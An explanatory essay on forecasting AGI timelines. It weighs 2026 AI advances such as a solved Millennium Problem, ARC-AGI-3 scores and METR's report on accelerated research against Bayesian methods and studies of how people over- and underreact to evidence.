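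The proof also answers an objection to the earlier results. Companies choose which successes to announce, so a list of solved problems may contain mostly those that happen to be easy for AI. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because more people had named it in advance than any other problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

Some people still explain each sign away, as Yudkowsky predicted in 2017. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic when AI began solving the Millennium Problems, seven questions with a prize of $1 million each. He compares the constant search for a new test to a shell game. But those colleagues may have assumed, as people once did about chess, that a machine that could solve such problems could also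 do most other things.

### Whether mathematics is a preview

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Problem about fluid flow.

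The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find important new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a theorem mostly for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company will use a training method that nobody understands. Patel also discussed the transformer with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. An AI good at combining known ideas might therefore find the next such method.

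Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has not moved as far. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion only partly about mathematics, his median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that better AI, working with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, would speed up its own improvement for long. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Erdil can therefore accept every proof of 2026 and keep his median, because none of them shows whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement when chips are scarce.

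Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 also refer to different events. Patel's date is for AI that matches the best experts, and full automation could come later if robots, factories or customers are slow to follow.

Christiano, who had put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold at 8%, has since changed his forecasts much more than his old plan required. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

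### What a checker adds

The main reason to discount these achievements is that mathematics has answers a computer can check. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 independent attempts. With a reliable checker, a company can run 5,000 attempts and have a better than 99% chance of finding a correct proof. Without the checker, it would have about five correct proofs among the 5,000 attempts and no easy way to identify them. The checker can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

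Formal checking also makes results easier to trust. In November, Aaronson noted that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed to be retracted, but none with certificates had. Most of the remaining risk lies in translating the theorem into Lean. Gasarch warns that someone may do this incorrectly, so that the computer verifies a different statement from the one intended.

If checkable answers explain the progress, AI should be much weaker on tasks without them. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. METR's staff judged none of the models' new evaluations useful, and no model did real office work to Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, admits that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Problems but can't do his video editor's job. Software shows a similar split. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive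 easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, models would have time horizons of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. But on METR's broader set of tasks, the best horizon is about a working week.

But AI's progress isn't limited to tasks where a computer can mark the answer. Models have become better at persuading people, and in *TasteVal* they chose experiments more efficiently than the experts. Both skills are harder to judge than a proof, though each study still had a measurable result. The evidence is thinnest for work whose value takes years to become clear. In an interview with Patel, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough.

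The dispute over AGI therefore depends partly on how easily AI research can be checked. Patel pointed out that a model's loss on unseen text exactly measures progress in pre-training, and that researchers can also test how fast a model learns an unfamiliar video game. The critic Cindy Wu replied that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel answered that good learning methods usually transfer. Developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models then became useful for many other things.

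Patel is probably right that AI research is more checkable than most jobs, but the checks are expensive. A computer can test thousands of short proofs in the time it takes to train one large model, and results from small models can mislead, as the disputes over optimizers showed. AI research therefore only partly meets Redwood Research's condition that a task be both easy and cheap to check. It is a less favourable case than mathematics, though much more favourable than video editing. Redwood still raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

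### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the video-game test Patel suggested. A model enters small game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the goal by acting. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100%, depending on the setup.

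A setup is the software around the model, which can determine how it sees the game, what it remembers and which tools it can use. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's explanation that the 100% came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The 70.3% came from the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so OpenAI appears to lead on highest scores but to trail when both models use the same setup.

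The 100% score shows that the model has the ability when engineers give it suitable support. The 70.3% score is better evidence of how a general system handles unfamiliar tasks, and it is the fair one to compare with the scores from March. The rise from March to 70.3% is still very large, although developers may have trained on similar games in the meantime. It is also evidence of rapid progress outside mathematics, but a game has a definite way to win, which most jobs lack.

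The gap between the two scores also matters for the date of AGI. If engineers had to adapt the software for every occupation, AI might have the necessary ability years before it could do most of the work, which would fit Erdil's date of 2040 better than an earlier one. Models would remove much of that delay if they could build good setups for themselves, and writing software is already one of the things they do best.

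## Turning the evidence into a new timeline

A forecaster who has sized an advance or judged an achievement still has to decide how far to move the forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance that a milestone, such as fully automated AI research, arrives by the end of 2030. One breakthrough on the forecaster's list has a 60% chance of appearing this year if the milestone will arrive by then, and a 20% chance if it won't. Out of 100 equally likely worlds:

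| | Milestone by 2030 | Later or never | Total | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough appears this year | 24 | 12 | 36 | 67% |
| It doesn't appear | 16 | 48 | 64 | 25% |

The possible rise is larger than the possible fall but less likely, so the two new forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 40% again. This average must match the current forecast, because a forecaster whose possible new forecasts averaged 50% would already have reason to believe 50% and should move there now.

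Progress that a forecaster already expects should barely change the forecast when it happens, but its absence can change it a lot. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that a milestone is near at 40%, and the chance that a benchmark record falls this year at 95% if the milestone is near and 88% if it isn't. A new record would then raise the forecast only to 42%, while a year without one would cut it to 22%.

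METR (2025) found this pattern when it asked experts and superforecasters about the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Both groups gave a higher chance if tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. They thought a similar result on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would give them little new information, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027.

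Disappointing results should also change a forecast very little if the forecaster expected them. When METR reported in November 2026 that models did badly on tasks requiring judgement, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America. The result should therefore have barely changed his forecast, though it might reasonably have changed that of someone who had expected the models to do well.

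The rule is much easier to apply to expectations that somebody wrote down. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, then describes what would have to happen through 2027 for it to be likely.

### Ten weak pieces of evidence

Small advances are hard to weigh because each one is only slightly more likely if AGI is near. Suppose a forecaster finds ten, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 2.6 and raise the probability that AGI is near from 40% to 63%. If all ten reflect a single trend, the last nine add nothing, and the probability should rise only to 42%.

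Most collections fall in between. If the ten items are all equally correlated and their errors follow a bell curve, they are worth 10 / (1 + 9r) independent items, where r is the correlation between any two items after accounting for whether AGI is near.

| Correlation (r) | Equivalent number of independent items | Forecast after all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 44% |
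| 1 | 1 | 42% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice, removes almost half of the update. Errors in the ratios also compound. Hardly anyone could tell by intuition whether a ratio is 1.05 or 1.15, yet ten independent items would raise the forecast to 52% at 1.05 and 73% at 1.15. Weighing a combined measure once, such as a year's rise in a capability index, is usually safer than weighing every advance that contributed to it.

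A forecaster can check whether two pieces of evidence share a cause by asking how surprising the second would be to someone who already knew about the first. Suppose a new model sets records in mathematics and in science, and each record alone would be twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. After seeing the mathematics record, the forecaster would have given the science record a 90% chance if AGI is near and 85% if it isn't. The science record therefore multiplies the odds that AGI is near by only 1.06. Together the two records raise a 40% forecast to 59%, whereas counting them as independent would raise it to 73%.

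Two reports may also rest on the same data. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published its assessment of the company. METR added outside judgement, which has some value, but it worked largely from Anthropic's own records. A forecaster who had revised their timeline in September because of the system card had less reason to revise it again in November.

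Two items are more likely to be separate evidence if they sometimes diverge, as coding and judgement did in METR's November tasks. So if models now began to design useful evaluations, that would add evidence beyond the coding trend.

### The same breakthrough as an event and a trend

A forecaster can count the same breakthrough twice, once when a company announces it and again when it makes a trend steeper. Someone who shortened a timeline because of o1 in 2024 might shorten it again a year later, after noticing that benchmark scores were rising faster. But o1 was important in large part because it made scores rise faster. The forecaster should compare the new slope with the one they would expect after such a breakthrough, and update only on the difference.

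METR's chart of Anthropic's progress, which shows a 1.9-fold increase in pace, raises this problem. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws the chart and finds that the data also fit a jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. This is only one plausible reading, because the fit leaves out the company's Sonnet models and dprkay chose the dividing point after seeing the data.

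Anthropic's index is rising by 29 points a year on METR's line and by about 25 in dprkay's version. A forecaster who already counted Mythos as a jump in April should extend the 25-point slope from today's level. Using 29 would count part of the jump twice and, if dprkay is right, put the index about 8 points too high after two years.

### Counting down the remaining breakthroughs

There are two common ways to turn breakthroughs into dates. One is to estimate how many are still missing and how often they arrive. Suppose AGI needs three more, and they arrive at random at an average rate of one a year. The chance that AGI arrives within t years is then:

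1 − e^(−t) × (1 + t + t²/2)

The probability reaches 50% at 2.7 years. If a breakthrough arrived tomorrow, two would remain and the median wait would fall to 1.7 years. If it arrived a year from now, the median date would not change, because one year of waiting plus 1.7 more is 2.7.

In this model, a year without a breakthrough would move the median date for AGI back by a full year, because three breakthroughs would still be missing and the median wait would still be 2.7 years. The table below shows the effect on the chance of AGI within three years of the start.

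| Breakthroughs in the first year | Chance of this happening | New chance of AGI within the original three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 32% |
| One | 37% | 59% |
| Two | 18% | 86% |
| Three or more | 8% | 100% |

The chance was 58% at the start. One breakthrough in the first year leaves it almost unchanged, however exciting the announcement, because the forecaster already expected about one a year.

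In practice, nobody knows the rate of breakthroughs. Suppose it is equally likely to be one every two years or three every two years. The median wait is then 2.9 years. A year without a breakthrough raises the probability of the slower rate from 50% to 73%, and the median wait from then grows to 4.1 years. The median date therefore moves back by more than two years, because a year has passed and the forecaster has learned that the field is probably slower.

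A breakthrough can lengthen a timeline if the forecaster is unsure how many are needed. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs either one more breakthrough or five, with equal probability. The median wait is 2.4 years. A breakthrough then arrives, and the resulting system is plainly not AGI. That rules out the one-breakthrough case and leaves four still to come, so the median wait rises to 3.7 years.

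The model also assumes that breakthroughs arrive independently. If AI helps researchers find the next one, the rate will rise after each success, and later waits will be shorter than estimated here.

### Extending a trend

The other way is to choose a measure of progress, estimate the level that AGI requires and extend the current trend until it reaches that level. If the Epoch Capabilities Index stands at 166, rises by 14 points a year and has to reach 194, AGI is two years away. A breakthrough that only keeps the index on trend doesn't change this forecast, because earlier breakthroughs helped to produce the trend. One that adds 7 points at once brings AGI forward by six months, and one that doubles the yearly rise cuts the wait from two years to one.

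The required level matters just as much, and there is much less evidence for it. If AGI needs 208 points instead of 194, the wait is three years. There is no agreed benchmark score for AGI.

Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is the best-known forecast of this kind. Cotra used comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI, and also estimated how fast developers' effective compute would grow. The forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the forecast's error to Cotra's expectation that software would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data suggested about 200%, or a tripling each year.

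Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. In Cotra's model, AGI was about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute away, which takes 22 years to cover at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

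Cotra had based the software estimate mainly on one study of image-recognition models, and wrote that this was the least-researched part of the forecast. The report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, argued that the report should have treated growth rates as uncertain and changing over time, which would have given early dates a higher probability. The corrected figures also need caution, because the rate of software progress is still very uncertain.

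### Which model to use

Yudkowsky objected to *Biological Anchors* partly because he expected a new way of building AI to make its calculations irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change had occurred by 2026, and the trends had shifted only twice, when training runs began to grow faster in about 2010 and when time horizons began to grow faster in about 2024, with reasoning models. This supports the idea that progress is smooth enough to measure, even though the forecast in *Biological Anchors* was about twenty years too late.

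Trends are the better guide when a measure has shown gradual progress for years and the milestone is not far beyond the range already measured. They are also a safer way to account for most small advances, because a trend includes their combined effect. Counting breakthroughs makes more sense for an ability that stays near zero while other abilities improve. Continual learning may be an example. But scores on a long task can also stay near zero despite steady progress if success depends on passing a threshold, so the forecaster should first look for a finer measure, such as the error rate on each step.

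The two models can also describe separate routes to AGI. Yudkowsky argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. Suppose the trend has a 40% chance of reaching AGI by 2035, and a new approach has an independent 30% chance. If either is enough, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 58%. If AGI needs both the scale that the trend provides and the new ideas, the chance is 12%. Many disagreements about timelines are about whether one route is enough or both are needed. A forecaster can state which they assume, since a single median doesn't show it.

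### Greenblatt's update in August 2025

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is a useful example of a timeline lengthening despite faster measured progress. Greenblatt, its author, reported that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Yet he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

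At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that much more reinforcement learning could plausibly bring very fast progress that year, which could have meant models with an eight-hour time horizon by August. The models fell short of that, and no release produced a very large jump. The change in his forecast for 2029 implies that he considered the year's results about half as likely in a world where full automation arrives by 2029 as in one where it doesn't.

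He also thought the results made it less likely that progress had been about to level off after GPT-4. The same evidence can therefore shorten one person's timeline and lengthen another's. Suppose two forecasters agree on how likely the year's results were under each of three hypotheses, but start with different beliefs.

| | Very fast progress | Steady progress | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of results like those of 2025 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
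| Optimist's belief, before and after | 30% → 20% | 60% → 78% | 10% → 2% |
| Sceptic's belief, before and after | 10% → 14% | 20% → 55% | 70% → 32% |

Both calculations are correct. The optimist's main alternative to very fast progress was steady progress, which predicted the results better than very fast progress did, while the sceptic's was stalling, which predicted them worse.

Greenblatt then checked whether a short timeline left enough time for each step. He gave about a 25% chance that models would succeed 80% of the time on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. For that to happen, the length of tasks that models can complete would have to double every 96 days, but he expected it to double every 170 days or so. From there, he thought automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps 3 to 18 months more.

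He concluded that most of the remaining ways to reach full automation before 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough that broke the trend. This forecast uses both models. The trend provides the main forecast, and breakthroughs account for most of the chance of an early date.

One commenter asked whether Greenblatt had read too much into GPT-5. OpenAI might have been trying to match its competitors with the smallest and cheapest model possible, while still developing better ones. If so, GPT-5 would have looked much the same whether AGI was near or far, and should have moved the forecast less. Greenblatt was also judging the year's other models, and the objection doesn't affect that evidence. Since then, METR's time horizon has doubled about every 110 days, which is closer to the fast path than to his forecast.

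### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes a computer model of how AI automates its own development. The version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. In the comments, a member of the group looked forward to good real-world data on such speedups, which the group could compare with the model's predictions.

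In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

They gave several reasons, some of which overlap. They switched to METR's new version of its time-horizon test, added recent models including Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The shorter doubling times came partly from the new test and the new models, so the three reasons are largely one piece of evidence. Fitting them together in one model can avoid counting that evidence three times, but a reader who treats them as independent arguments will change their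 forecast too much.

Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought full coding automation required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles steadily every four months, this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 affected his estimates of both how fast the trend was rising and how far it had to go. Changing both is legitimate if the model's practical usefulness revealed something its test score did not, but the two changes are still not independent.

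The group also compared events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*. If the world kept moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, automated coding would arrive in 2028. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI was helping researchers only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted for that date. The group replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction. Revenue is less closely tied to the benchmark trend than another test score would be, so it adds more evidence, though better models raise both revenue and scores.

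### Filtering the model after METR's report

METR's November report surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

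All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

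The group included the new evidence by filtering their simulations. The model simulates many possible histories, each with different values for unknown quantities, such as how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments. They kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026 and looked at what happened next. They also tried several simpler extrapolations.

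| Method | Estimated arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's skill at choosing experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Filter the full model for 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

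When the group also required a 1.2x acceleration in May, the filtered model gave a later date. In many of the histories that matched November alone, the acceleration must have grown faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x.

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share inputs. Several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about its own staff and research. If Anthropic's pace turned out to be 1.3 times its old one, most of these dates would move later.

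Filtering for a single value also treats an uncertain estimate as an exact measurement. METR's range for the overall speedup was 1.3x to 3x. Suppose the model gives a 4% chance that AI's true contribution is at least 1.7x, and that a report like METR's has a 60% chance of appearing if so and a 10% chance otherwise. The report should then raise the probability from 4% to only 20%, but a strict filter in effect raises it to 100%.

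A good reply is that the surprise may show that the model was wrong. Suppose the forecaster had allowed a 10% chance that the model was badly mistaken and, if it was, a 50% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more. Given the same report, the chance that the speedup is really that large is then 36%. But if the model was mistaken, the few histories that survive the filter are also a poor guide to 2027, because they come from the same equations with unusual settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. Their final forecasts draw on judgement and other evidence as well as on the filtered model.

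### Disputes over the November update

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes at first largely endorsing METR's findings, then coming to think that people were updating too quickly. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli calculated that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

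If the effects multiply, that would leave about 1.4x of the 1.7x for AI's help to researchers. By Cotra's method, research labour would then need to increase about threefold, rather than fourfold to sixfold. Tadepalli thinks a large increase in experimental compute is very likely, since a company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who have become more productive. AI would still be an indirect cause of the acceleration, but the supply of chips would limit how long it could continue.

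Tadepalli also tested the claimed speedups by asking what a company would give up for them. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speedup of only 1.3x. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the survey covered a different company. Even so, the result makes it hard to take literally the 12x speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

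Google DeepMind's latest models caught up with the leading models on many benchmarks, even though its reported results on automating research looked closer to OpenAI's than to those METR described at Anthropic. If AI's help were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that a gap between the companies' unreleased models probably remains.

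Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly on when AI will automate AI research and moderately on whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. That acceleration depends on a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour produces more research despite limited compute, and the research produces better models.

Davidson saw strong new evidence that better models supply more labour. He saw much less evidence about whether compute would become a bottleneck later, because a doubling of speed so far rules out only the most severe bottlenecks. He argued that anyone who accepts that progress is faster, but doubts that AI supplied much extra labour, must believe that research effort produces better models more easily than they had thought. But if Tadepalli's explanation is right and the company simply used more experimental compute,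 progress could be faster without any part of the loop being stronger than people had believed.

How much the report should have changed a forecast also depended on what the forecaster already believed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor changes to his forecast because he had already taken the companies' earlier statements about their internal progress seriously. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and others are making changes they should have made months earlier.

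The forecast for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also depends on how quickly AI advances in other fields after it automates AI research. Lifland and colleagues give such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli objects that people with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but expect progress in other fields to wait for data that is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that question. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that other fields will follow quickly. If METR's report raises their estimate for automated AI research in 2027 from 20% to 60%, the chance of both rises from 4% to 12%. For a forecaster who puts the later step at 80%, it rises from 16% to 48%.

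## Checking whether updates are the right size

Two forecasters can agree that METR's November report shortens their timelines, yet one may move their forecast by 2 percentage points and the other by 20. Neither will learn who was right until the milestone arrives or its deadline passes. Until then, they can learn from experiments on how people weigh evidence and check their own past forecasts for signs of error.

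### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Laboratory studies usually find that people update too little, but prices in financial markets often swing more than the news seems to justify, as if investors updated too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

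In their first experiment, 500 people read about two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer chose a deck at random and drew one card. Participants saw its suit and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers changed the mix of suits to vary the card's likelihood ratio from 1.02, which is almost no evidence, to 20.

Nearly everyone updated in the right direction. But participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as they were. Strength here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Participants overreacted to cards with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to cards above it. Augenblick and colleagues think that people can tell which way evidence points but only roughly how strong it is, so their estimates of its strength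 lean towards a moderate value.

The results fit a simple curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

For a forecaster who starts at 40%, the curve predicts these errors:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio the forecaster acts on | Correct new forecast | Predicted new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 42% | 44% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 67% | 63% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 87% | 78% |

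If people treat AI news as they treat cards, they will overreact to small advances and underreact to breakthroughs. An error of a point or two on one small advance hardly matters, but small advances arrive constantly. Ten independent ones, each with a ratio of 1.1, should raise a 40% forecast to 63%, but someone who overreacts to each of them as the curve predicts will end up at 74%. Someone who treats all ten as one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 2.6, will end up at 61%, much closer to the correct figure.

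Cards are very different from AI news, but the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each shot. The fans overreacted to shots in the first quarter, which reveal little about the final result, and underreacted to shots in the fourth. Betting prices on about 260,000 sporting events showed a similar pattern, as did about 20 years of prices for options on American shares. One week's news also rarely reveals much about 2035, so people forecasting that far ahead will probably tend to overreact to it.

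The prediction is less reliable when people can't tell which way the evidence points, because they tend to stay near their starting forecast. The kind of question may matter too. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people underreacted when judging a hidden state of affairs but overreacted when forecasting outcomes from the same information. A forecaster might therefore be slow to accept that AI progress has sped up, yet change their predicted date for AGI too much.

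### Small steps and large ones

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who had forecast world politics in a four-year tournament. The researchers measured how each person updated on half of their questions and how accurate they were on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.5 for a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question.

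| Average Brier score | Small updates | Large updates |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent updates | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Infrequent updates | 0.39 | 0.43 |

People who made frequent, small updates did best. The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed theirs by 11.

A forecaster can't copy this success just by making smaller updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with updates up to 30% smaller, scores worsened by as much as 4%. Updates 20% to 30% larger would have improved scores very slightly. Small updates were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, which needed little correction. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than others but improved as they followed the news.

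A small average update is also compatible with large updates on rare, strong evidence. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in one direction or the other for eleven months of the year, and a breakthrough in the remaining month has a ratio of 6. A forecaster near 40% will move by about 2 points in an ordinary month and by 40 points, to 80%, after the breakthrough. The average monthly update is about 5 points, but a forecaster who capped every update at 5 points would take eight months to reach 80%.

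Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release a few highly informative results. AI research produces both minor results and highly informative ones, so a forecaster should expect many small updates and be ready for an occasional large one.

### A test that doesn't need the outcome

Accuracy scores are little help with AGI forecasts that may not resolve for years. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that can be used before the outcome is known. It relies on the fact that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain.

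The uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

A little algebra shows why. If the forecast changes from p to p + d, its uncertainty falls by:

d² − (1 − 2p)d

A well-calibrated forecaster can't predict the direction of the next change, d, so d averages zero. The second term therefore also averages zero, and the expected fall in uncertainty is the average of d².

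Suppose a forecaster's probability for an AI milestone goes from 40% to 55%, 35%, 60% and finally 45%. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 0.1475. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rose slightly from 0.24 to 0.2475. This much movement with no drop in uncertainty suggests overreaction.

A single path is weak evidence, however, because even a perfect forecaster's estimates can move a lot. Suppose someone forecasts whether two coin tosses will both come up heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero and the movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty, but half of all paths move far more than that.

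Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07 by the time the question resolves. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which is still almost nine times the movement in the example.

Forecasters therefore need to add up the movement in many forecasts and compare it with the total fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the standard statistical version of their test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 20 paths like the one above. They applied it to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 political events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Twenty forecasts about AI may provide much less evidence than 20 independent forecasts, because a single announcement can move them all.

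The test works for the probability of a stated event, such as AGI by the end of 2032, but not for an expected date. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, while an expected date can shift by decades for good reasons if very late dates are possible. The test can also fail to detect that a forecaster always errs in the same direction. A forecaster who repeatedly started at 50% and moved to 75% would pass, because movement equals the fall in uncertainty for any single step from 50%. Forecasters should also check whether most of their updates point the same way. If so, they may be adjusting too slowly.

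### How forecasts of AI have scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were too optimistic, though only slightly in Todd's view. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months, or up to three times as long.

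| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

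Todd made the first two forecasts in August 2025 as part of an expert panel, and most of the panel expected even less. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

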